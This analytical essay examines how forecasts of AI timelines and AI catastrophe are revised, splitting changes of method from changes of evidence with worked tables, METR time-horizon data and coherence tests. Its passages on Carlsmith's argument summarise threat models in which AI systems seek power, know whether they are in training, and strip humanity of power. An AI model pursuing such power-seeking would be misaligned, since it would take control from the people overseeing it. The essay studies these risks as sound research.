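The gap between the two sides' estimates narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between them fell from 12 to 8, which looks like much less progress toward agreement. Karger was reluctant to put much weight on the convergence and thought that news during the tournament, rather than persuasion, might have caused it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

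As with forecast dates, a change in the mix of respondents can look like a change of opinion. If everyone held the final median of their group, the mean would be 1.7% for a panel with equal numbers of experts and superforecasters, and 2.5% for a panel with four experts for every superforecaster.

The evidence on which group to trust is indirect so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI progress, however, superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison, and Robins mentions that they gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a stronger reason to doubt their timelines than to doubt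 their view of how well society would cope with powerful AI, which no resolved question has tested.

The skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration didn't expect short-term news to settle their disagreement either. They estimated how various events by 2030 would change their views, and the answer to even the most informative question would have narrowed the 25-point gap between them by only about one point.

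### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Some forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave six premises about what will be true by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
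| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
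| **All six** | **5.1%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the total was now above 10%. He gave neither an exact figure nor new values for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed. Shorter timelines alone can't account for the revision, because raising premise 1 to 100% and leaving the other five numbers unchanged would bring the product to only 7.9%.

Raising the premises at 65% to 74%, the one at 80% to 91% and those at 40% to 46% would have been enough to give 10%. None of these small changes would attract much attention on its own, and a forecaster might struggle to name the evidence for any of them.

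The product also depends on how the forecaster divides the argument. Premise 5, at 40%, could be split into two claims, that people fail to contain the early incidents and that the AI systems then take all power. A perfectly consistent forecaster would choose two probabilities that multiply to 40%, such as 80% and 50%. A real forecaster, asked about each claim afresh, might say 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30% and lower the total from 5.1% to 3.9%. Answers of 80% and 70% would raise the total to 7.2%. The forecaster could give either pair of answers without having learned anything or changed any belief about the world.

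Splitting a catastrophe scenario into more steps may lower its estimated probability. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine what they would think if the earlier premises had come true. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage and nobody had contained it, a forecaster should be much more pessimistic than today, but may still answer from today's point of view. A forecaster who rates every step 80% likely gets 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve. The bias reverses if the steps are things that must all go right for humanity to survive, because the same habit then lowers the estimated chance of survival.

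Others have divided Carlsmith's argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a separate step for whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. It also separates the question of whether AI will have misaligned goals from the question of whether AI with such goals will seek power. The paper matches these claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table but says that they are not identical, so filling in the table with Carlsmith's percentages would produce a forecast that nobody had made.

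### Two estimates reissued with reasons

Robins published a personal estimate of AI doom in 2025 and another in August 2026, and explained the difference in unusual detail. Robins starts with a list of claims that would each rule out doom if true, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". Robins gives each claim a probability, combines the probabilities into an "inside view", and then adjusts the result for other people's views.

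| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Final estimate | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The inside view moved by less than five points. Rapid AI progress raised it, while the response of companies and officials to recent AI incidents lowered it. Most of the fivefold increase came from a change in how Robins adjusted the inside view. In 2025 Robins cut it by more than a factor of ten because humanity had always survived, superforecasters weren't worried, and AI developers and governments didn't seem to be either. In 2026 Robins called this a mistake and kept only the superforecasters' estimate, with a weight of 60%.

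Applying the new rule to the old inside view gives about 15.5%, so by this calculation the change of rule accounts for 12 of the 14 points. This doesn't fully separate the effect of the new method from the effect of new evidence, because one reason for no longer deferring to insiders was that many of them had begun to warn of catastrophe during the year, which is itself evidence.

The new rule also mixes outcomes. It uses the superforecasters' figure of 0.88%, which is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Using their figure for 2100 would have given 18.3%, so the choice makes little difference here, though it would matter more to someone with a lower inside view. The starting point is also uncertain. A forum copy of the 2025 article is titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, so Robins presumably corrected the number later.

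Forecasts about biology provide a much clearer example of revision in response to evidence. The company Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much access to AI chatbots improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. The outcome and the year stayed the same, so a change in the question can't explain the drop. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this could have been because participants had seen the trial results or because they had seen one another's answers.

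### Risk with and without further precautions

A forecast of an AI catastrophe may lead people to prevent it, and forecasters try to allow for this. In giving premise 5 a probability of 40%, for example, Carlsmith took into account that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. In the institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters likewise expected warning events to prompt protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity.

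Greater danger can therefore lower the estimate. In this example, an alarming incident makes governments much more likely to adopt strong precautions, which cut the risk by three quarters.

| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without further precautions | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of strong precautions | 30% | 90% |
| Risk with strong precautions | 5% | 7.5% |
| **Overall risk** | **15.5%** | **9.75%** |

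In this hypothetical case, AI is 50% more dangerous than the forecaster thought, but the headline risk estimate has fallen by more than a third because the forecaster expects people to take precautions. If officials relax because of the lower estimate, those precautions may never be taken. Robins' revision contains a small real example of the same effect, in which non-catastrophic incidents raised the estimated probability that people would identify and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%.

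Forecasters need two series, one for the risk without further precautions and one for the overall risk. The first, like a timeline that assumes no slowdown, is more useful to governments. The second suits someone who has to plan around whatever governments do, such as an insurer. If forecasters also published the chance of precautions, readers could see why the two series had moved apart.

Comparing a number from one series with a number from the other produces another false trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard the general AI Impacts question, but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", presumably to make people imagine that nobody holds AI development back. The mean before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper doesn't present this as a trend, and lists the self-selected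 audience, the different population, the use of answer ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress as likely reasons for the gap. Counting the new wording, the surveys differ in five ways, so the data can't show how much the added word contributed.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how to estimate risk separately under different conditions. Its 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, and 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same experts how particular safeguards would change the risk. Repeating each of these questions in a later round would show whether the danger, the expected protection or both had changed.

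Estimates of risk "without further precautions" are comparable across years only if "further" is measured from a fixed date. Suppose companies adopt a safeguard in 2027 that halves the risk. The 2028 estimate will fall by half if the forecaster counts the safeguard as part of the baseline, but not if the baseline includes only precautions in force in January 2027. Either baseline is reasonable, but a forecaster who switches between them will report a change in risk that comes only from the switch.

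## How to separate a change of method from a change of evidence

To separate a change of method from a change of evidence, we need one forecast that applies the old method to the new evidence and another that applies the new method to the old evidence. Few people publish these forecasts.

### Four forecasts instead of two

Suppose a forecast for some milestone moves from 2031 to 2030, and the forecaster also works out the other two combinations.

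| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2031 | 2029 |
| New method | 2034 | 2030 |

Let m₀ and e₀ be the old method and evidence, and m₁ and e₁ the new ones. One way to get from 2031 to 2030 is to add the new evidence first and then switch methods:

evidence effect = F(m₀, e₁) − F(m₀, e₀) = 2029 − 2031 = −2 years

method effect = F(m₁, e₁) − F(m₀, e₁) = 2030 − 2029 = +1 year

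The other way is to switch methods first:

method effect = F(m₁, e₀) − F(m₀, e₀) = 2034 − 2031 = +3 years

evidence effect = F(m₁, e₁) − F(m₁, e₀) = 2030 − 2034 = −4 years

Both routes add up to −1 year, and neither is wrong. They disagree about the parts because the new method reacts twice as strongly to this evidence as the old one does. The size of the disagreement is the interaction:

interaction = F(m₁, e₁) − F(m₁, e₀) − F(m₀, e₁) + F(m₀, e₀) = −2 years

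If the interaction is zero, the order doesn't matter. It was zero for the forecaster who raised the required time horizon from 1,024 to 4,096 hours, because that change adds two doublings whatever the latest measurement is.

When the order does matter, the usual solution is to average each effect over the two orders. Here, the evidence moved the date 3 years earlier (the average of 2 and 4), and the method moved it 2 years later (the average of 1 and 3). The published date moved only 1 year earlier, so a reader who saw only the dates would have missed the 3-year effect of the evidence.

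This average is the simplest case of the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each player a share of the group's winnings equal to what that player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) uses the Shapley value as the basis of a general method for splitting up economic statistics. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) states that it is the only rule with these four properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order of substitution doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the result gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome (if the outcome doubles, so do they).

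The Shapley split gives each cause half of the interaction. This is only a convention, and sometimes a poor one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model began to use AI companies' revenue. A new revenue figure affects the newer model's forecast but not the older model's, which had no input for it. The Shapley split would attribute half of that effect to the change of method, even if the revenue figure was a complete surprise. In such cases it is clearer to list the interaction separately, which in the example above gives −2 years for evidence, +3 for method and −2 for the interaction.

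Years are also a better unit for reporting the parts than percentages. In the example, evidence accounts for 300% of the net change and method for −200%, which is correct but useless. Audoly and colleagues warn that shares can mislead when some contributions are negative.

The same approach works for more than two causes, but each added cause doubles the number of forecasts. Three causes need 8 forecasts and can be ordered in 6 ways, while four need 16 and can be ordered in 24. The AI Futures Project attributed the five-year delay in its December 2025 forecast to four causes, so separating them fully would take 16 runs of the model. A computer can do that easily, but no survey team could field 16 versions of a survey. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping causes to reduce the number of forecasts needed.

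### One AI model measured four ways

METR's change of tasks and software in January 2026 provides a real example with all four cells. For OpenAI's model o3, METR published the 50% time horizon for every combination, in minutes:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The evidence is fixed here because o3 itself didn't change. The whole increase from 94 to 119 minutes therefore comes from changes to two parts of the method.

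Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to compare them as ratios, which is the same as working on a log scale. The new tasks multiplied o3's horizon by 1.23 with the old software and by 1.53 with the new, a geometric mean of 1.37. The new software multiplied it by 0.83 on the old tasks and by 1.03 on the new ones, a geometric mean of 0.92. The product of the two means is 1.27, which matches the total change in o3's horizon (119/94). At 131 days per doubling, the new tasks made o3 look about 60 days more advanced, and the new software made it look about 15 days less advanced.

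The relevant error when comparing these numbers is how much a horizon would change if METR repeated the measurement. METR's confidence intervals are wider, running from 39 to 150 minutes for the 78-minute horizon and from 73 to 201 minutes for the 119-minute one, because they also allow for a different choice of tasks. That uncertainty doesn't matter when the same tasks run on two programs.

Suppose that error is typically 10% and independent in each cell. The average effects of the tasks and the software are then each uncertain by about 10%, and the interaction by about 20%. The effect of the tasks (a factor of 1.37) would be about three times its typical error, so it is probably real. The effect of the software (0.92) would be smaller than its typical error. The interaction (1.24) would be about the size of its typical error, so there would be no need to explain why the new software seems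 to suit the new tasks better.

METR also compared the old and new software task by task, which is a more sensitive test than comparing horizons. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, so that part of the difference is probably not due to chance. When scores were averaged over the five models compared, 51 tasks had higher scores with the old software and 31 with the new, but the difference was statistically significant for only 3 tasks.

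METR published all four cells for two other models as well. Here are the average effects, calculated in the same way:

| | New tasks | New software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 0.74 | × 0.74 | × 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | × 0.98 | × 1.04 | × 1.02 |
| o3 | × 1.37 | × 0.92 | × 1.27 |

The effect of the new tasks increases with the model's ability, which made METR's trend since 2023 steeper. The effect of the software has no such pattern. GPT-4o's figures are rough because METR rounded its horizons on the new tasks to 6 and 5 minutes, and rounding alone could account for the difference between them.

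### Filling an empty cell

Usually at least one of the four cells is missing. The easiest to fill is the old method on the new evidence, because the forecaster only has to keep the old method running alongside the new one for one more round, which is called a parallel run. Since August 2026, visitors to the AI Futures Project's website have been able to switch its model between time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, which makes a parallel run partly possible. The time horizon setting isn't quite the old model, because the August code changes apply to it too.

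The project's parallel run in November was more informative. Kokotajlo's August median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about the end of 2028. On the new evidence, the existing model gave February 2027 and a simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027. If we treat that extrapolation as the new method, the evidence moved the date nearly two years earlier and the change of method moved it five to seven months later. These differences are approximate because the dates may rest on different authors' parameters. To measure the effect of the method first and the evidence second, someone would have to run the simpler extrapolation on what was known in August.

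A backcast fills the opposite cell by applying the new method to the old evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* has the material for a partial example:

| | Data available to the original authors | Data up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 2053 | missing |
| Davidson's 2023 model | 2043 | 2030 |

Davidson's changes to the model made the forecast date 10 years earlier. John Crox then reran Davidson's model with newer data and projections from Epoch AI, which made the date another 13 years earlier. So with the method changed first, 10 years of the total change come from method and 13 from evidence.

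We can estimate the missing cell roughly. Both original models assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 10.7-fold. At a constant rate, the faster growth produces the same total increase in 54% of the time, so Cotra's 33 years from 2020 shrink to about 18, giving 2038. Changing the evidence first therefore attributes 15 years to evidence and 8 to method, and averaging over both orders gives 14 and 9.

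The true value of the missing cell could easily be several years from 2038, because Cotra's model didn't assume constant growth. But an error in that cell changes each average by only half as much. If the right date were 2032, the averages would be 17 years for evidence and 6 for method, so evidence would still be the larger cause.

The new data also reflect a change of method. Most of the difference in growth comes from algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at 200%. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard for AI. Part of the increase from 30% to 200% therefore comes from measuring progress on harder tasks, and would have appeared even if algorithms had improved only as fast as Cotra expected.

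Backcasts are less reliable when people set the parameters by judgment, because a forecaster who knows how 2026 turned out can't easily choose the values that would have seemed sensible in 2025. The safest approach is to fix the new method's parameters before running it on the data available at an earlier date, and to change only those that the earlier data determine.

Survey organizers can't backcast, because they can't go back to 2023 and ask researchers a new question. They can do a parallel run by randomly giving half of the respondents the old wording and half the new. Both halves have the same evidence on average, so the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the wording. If individual answers typically vary by 25 percentage points around the mean, 700 people per wording would measure that effect to within about 2.6 points, and 100 people per wording to within about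 7. The organizers should say that they can measure the effect of new evidence only under the old wording, and the effect of the new wording only under the new evidence.

A fixed panel includes only the people who answered both times. The difference between the full group's result and the panel's is the effect of changing respondents.

For AI tests, the equivalent is to run the same models on the old and new versions while those models are still available. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks using the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. One overlapping model isn't enough to convert old scores into new ones. Using only o3 would have raised every old METR score by about a quarter, while using only GPT-4o would have cut them nearly in half. The models used for the conversion should include some close in ability to those where the old scores end and the new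 ones begin.

Sometimes evidence is missing, as with the data Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. Mother Jones quotes a skeptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Outside forecasters can't apply their own methods to the redacted data. They can only use METR's conclusion, so their forecasts also depend on how much they trust METR's judgment.

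### What coherent revisions look like

Another check needs only a series of published probabilities for the same event. It relies on a coherent forecaster's expected revision being zero, because if you expected your forecast to end up higher on average, you should already have raised it. For example, if you give a milestone a 40% chance and think there is an even chance that next month's news will raise this to 60%, you must also think there is an even chance that it will fall to 20%.

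In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had some private information, planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months, and expected to update toward somewhat shorter timelines. Taken literally, his forecast had a nonzero expected revision. It might still be coherent if he thought a small move to an earlier date was likely and a large move to a later date was possible. In April his median moved earlier by more than a year.

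Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test of how much a forecaster moves. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For one revision from p to q, the difference between them is

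movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The factor 2p − 1 is known before the revision, and p − q averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

Their example is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, so movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

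Forecasts that move much more than the fall in uncertainty justifies suggest that the forecaster keeps changing their mind without learning much. In data on over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than was justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others.

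A coherent forecaster who changes method without saying so can fail this test. Suppose a forecaster with no new evidence switches between two models, one giving 40% and the other 60%. After four switches, movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. A forecast that starts at 40% should have an expected movement of only 0.24 before the question resolves.

Smaller variations in method also add up. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected movement of each revision. Differences in method that randomly shift each published number by about 10 percentage points would therefore add 0.02 per revision. Over three years, a quarterly forecast that starts at 40% would gain 0.24 of spurious movement, as much movement as it should have in total.

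A single permanent change of method can bias the test in either direction. A jump from 75% to 60% looks like excess movement because uncertainty rises. A jump from 60% to 75% looks like too little movement because uncertainty falls by more than the squared change. If the forecast starts at exactly 50%, the test can't detect a jump of any size because 2p − 1 is zero, so a forecaster could move from 50% to 90% for no reason and still pass.

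The test also doesn't work on the median dates that most AI forecasters publish. Suppose a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has a 20% chance of arriving each year. The median is year 4. If the milestone doesn't arrive in year 1 (an 80% chance), the median moves to year 5, and if it does (a 20% chance), the date moves three years earlier, to year 1. The expected revision is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 years even though the forecaster is coherent, so a median that keeps moving later doesn't prove bias.

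The mean date in this example is year 5, and its expected revision is zero (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4). Augenblick and Rabin extend their test to means, but the extended test also requires the forecast's variance. They show that without the variance, even the most erratic series of means could be rational. The practical solution is to test the probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed date instead, such as the end of 2030.

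Few AI forecasters have a long enough record for these tests. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement (the sum of squared revisions) of about 2.07. Exceeding it would take 52 revisions of 20 percentage points each. Their more powerful test pools many forecasts, and they recommend using it only if total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 such revisions. One person who revises quarterly would need almost 19 years to make that many. A platform or a large panel could collect them quickly, but AI forecasts often respond to the same news, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

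A test can fail for reasons other than an unmarked change of method. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster might overreact to every new benchmark score and then underreact to inside data from an AI company. Zvi's complaint that the November revisions were overdue is about this kind of underreaction.

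Analysts can tell these explanations apart with parallel runs. Each time the method changes, an analyst can run the old method on the new evidence, count the movement from the old forecast to that result, and then start a new series from the new method's forecast. The equality holds for any stretch of a coherent series, so the analyst can add up the stretches.

Not every change of method should be excluded in this way. If forecasters change the milestone, the respondents or the type of average, the new number measures a different quantity, and the series should break. But a forecaster who rebuilds a model of the same event has changed their mind about that event, so the series should continue. Coherent forecasters allow in advance for the chance that their models are wrong, as Lifland did when he added time for unknown mistakes, so these corrections should also average out to zero. If the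 corrections keep moving the forecast in the same direction, the forecaster should start adjusting for future corrections in advance.

### When evidence changes the method

The main objection to splitting a revision into method and evidence is that evidence is often the reason for changing the method. METR added longer tasks because AI models were solving the old ones. If a forecaster drops a model because its predictions were wrong, it seems perverse to say that evidence played no part in the resulting change in the date.

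The November revision is an extreme case. Even the most aggressive version of the old method had given evidence this strong a probability of less than 4%, so hardly anyone should believe the date from the parallel run. Forecasters can still calculate the split between method and evidence, but the old method's result is no longer a neutral standard. They can warn readers by publishing the old method's probability for the new evidence next to the parallel run.

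For less extreme cases, it helps to add a third category, method changes prompted by evidence. These are changes a forecaster would not have made without a particular observation. To keep the category from covering every change that follows some news, a change should count only if the forecaster can name the observation, explain why it bears on the part of the method that changed, and say what effect the opposite observation would have had.

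Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026 is a good test, because it combined a shorter doubling time for the time horizon with a lower requirement for an Automated Coder. With the same simplification as before, an 80% horizon of one hour that doubles at a constant rate, these are the waiting times in months:

| | Doubling time of 5.5 months | Doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon of 3 years | 69 | 50 |
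| Required horizon of 1 year | 60 | 44 |

Averaged over both orders, the shorter doubling time saves 17.5 months and the lower requirement saves 7.5. (The actual revision was smaller, about a year and a half in total.)

The lower requirement fits the third category fairly well. Kokotajlo named the observation that prompted it, how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. The connection also makes sense, because if a model with an 80% horizon of little more than an hour is already more useful than he expected, AI may not need such a long horizon to replace engineers. In December he had been unsure whether the requirement was one month or 100 years, a range of about ten doublings, so a strong impression could reasonably move his estimate a lot. But he didn't say what would have made him raise the requirement, so the change fully meets only the first condition.

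The shorter doubling time comes mostly from new evidence, although the April update also cites a change of method. In December Kokotajlo already knew that the horizon had recently doubled about every four months, but he was inclined to expect growth to slow toward its long-run average because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. Three new models then stayed on the fast trend, which counted against that expectation. METR's switch to new tasks also contributed, but nobody can say how much, because results for the new models on the old tasks are missing.

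About 30% of the shift in this simple model comes from a method change prompted by evidence, and most of the rest probably comes from evidence alone. With only two categories, we would have to classify the lower requirement as either pure method, which ignores the evidence from Opus 4.6, or pure evidence, which hides that Kokotajlo chose the new value by judgment.

The category should leave out the August change, which was mainly an ordinary change of method even though it came after eight months of news. In December Kokotajlo had announced that if a reliable trend in coding uplift became available, he would re-estimate his parameters and might rebuild the model around uplift. Announcing this in advance is the best protection against inventing a reason afterward. In August the project made uplift its preferred method, but measurements of uplift still disagreed widely. Lifland and colleagues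 justified the change by citing weaknesses of time horizons, such as not knowing which horizon an Automated Coder needs, but Kokotajlo had already described those weaknesses in December.

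## Judging an old forecast after the measure has changed

The test a forecast refers to may have a successor by the time the forecast comes due. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th about 40 hours. She started from the 4 hours 49 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached on METR's first task suite, TH1. METR replaced that suite 15 days after her forecast, corrected its curve fit in March and released another suite, TH2, in November. The forecast comes due on 31 December, and METR no longer reports the measure Cotra started from.

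### Four ways to score the same forecast

The strictest option is to score the forecast on the old version of the measure. METR still publishes its TH1 results, but they end with models from November 2025, so someone would have to run the newest models on the old tasks. The nearest substitute is TH1.1, where the best result in May was about 16 hours, close to the limit of what those tasks can measure. Cotra's median looks 50% too high compared with that result, although she soon decided that her median was far too low. Scoring on the old version therefore rewards forecasters who guess the upper limit of a test. A forecast of the 80% horizon could have been scored for longer, because the same tasks can still measure much longer horizons at that success rate, as Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

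A grader can also convert the forecast to the new version of the measure, using models that were tested on both versions. Opus 4.5's horizon was 11% higher on TH1.1 than on TH1, and GPT-5's was 55% higher, so Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours becomes 27 hours on TH1.1 if the grader uses Opus 4.5 and 37 hours if the grader uses GPT-5. A good conversion rewards people who predicted AI's abilities well. But if the outcome were 30 hours, her median would be too low under the first conversion and too high under the second, so the grader should choose the conversion before seeing the result.

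Scoring an old forecast on both the old and new versions of the measure shows whether the choice of version changes the result. It also favors forecasts that are accurate on both, provided the grader reports both scores and the forecaster doesn't quote only the better one.

Voiding a question when its test is replaced favors cautious forecasters, because testers often replace a test when AI has outgrown it. Suppose two people forecast whether AI will reach a certain level on each of ten tests. The bold forecaster always says 50% and the cautious one always says 10%. AI reaches the level on five tests, and the testers replace only those five. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Over all ten questions, the bold forecaster averages 0.25 and the cautious one 0.41. If the grader voids the five questions whose tests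 were replaced, the cautious forecaster's average drops to 0.01 and the bold one's stays at 0.25.

The best starting point is the forecast's own wording. Cotra predicted the longest horizon "reported". She noted that METR would need new tasks, which would somewhat change the mix, but she wasn't "thinking too hard about that now". A TH2 result counts under that wording, and a converted score can go next to it. The grader can still use a test that gives only a lower bound. For example, if METR could say only that the best model's horizon was above 16 hours, the grader could score the probability Cotra gave to that, which was a little under 80%.

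### Cotra's reassessment

Cotra returned to her forecast within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On 20 February METR had estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the March correction cut to 12. (The post calls January "last month" but gives the corrected figure, so she presumably edited it.)

Her prediction was equivalent to 2.3 doublings from Opus 4.5. The increase from 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, but that comparison mixes two suites and two curve fits. On TH1.1 before the correction, Opus 4.5 had 5 hours 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 14.5 hours, which is 1.4 doublings. Either way, in the two and a half months between the two releases, AI made roughly 60% of the progress she had expected by the end of December.

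The correction therefore barely affects Cotra's conclusion. The very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem, since at its lower end the model would be no better than Opus 4.5. But she also had evidence that didn't depend on the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them every time.

She also found that her extrapolation had been too cautious given what she knew in January. Starting from 5 hours at the beginning of the year, these growth rates give very different horizons for the end of it:

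| Growth assumed | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| One doubling every 212 days (2019–2025) | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year, her rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| One doubling every 118 days (since 2024) | 43 hours |
| One doubling every 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours |

She had raised the 20 hours to 24 to allow for a faster recent trend. She had also counted from January instead of from the release of Opus 4.5 in November, which left out more than a month of growth.

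The January forecast was about the longest horizon METR would report. Her new guess of over 100 hours is slightly different, because it is about what METR would find if it could make suitable tasks, which she doubted it could.

Some of Cotra's other predictions for 2026 don't depend on a test version. She was about 80% confident that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and a cake that fits the theme. That prediction has no test suite that could be replaced, but someone still has to decide whether the party counts and how much computing the AI may use. Where a direct test would cost too much, she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know current AI well.

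### What the forecasts for 2025 got wrong

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, had forecast AI progress in 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public concern.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
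| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The errors went in both directions. Respondents expected too little progress on Cybench and OSWorld, too much on SWE-bench, and only about half the actual revenue. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons, which it did.

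Several of these results depend on the version of the measure. The 25% starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, but Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 at most 18.7%. If that gap of about six points persisted, the outcome on OpenAI's version would have been around 47%, and the forecast that was nearly perfect on Epoch AI's version would have been seven points too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. After Epoch AI wrote its review, OSWorld's final score rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, and this increase doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

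A better baseline would have improved the revenue forecasts only a little. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

Epoch AI had to leave one question unresolved because OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in April. Respondents had given a 40% chance that the company would raise its risk level for persuasion.

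### AI 2027 at 65% and at 70–90%

Anyone grading a scenario with dozens of predictions also has the problem of combining the results. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expressed each quantitative result as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65. In August, the project put it at 0.7 to 0.9.

The early figure depended heavily on the weights. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the project averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Without the categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The authors' choice was sensible because they considered compute less informative than direct signs of AI's abilities. The score for the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, also depends on the scoring method. Its 69 graded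 forecasts score 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial ones.

The result also depended on the reference curve. After an adjustment for TH1.1, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the authors had originally shared, which contained an error. The graph is the fairer standard for the published forecast because readers saw it, while the central run is better for judging the model.

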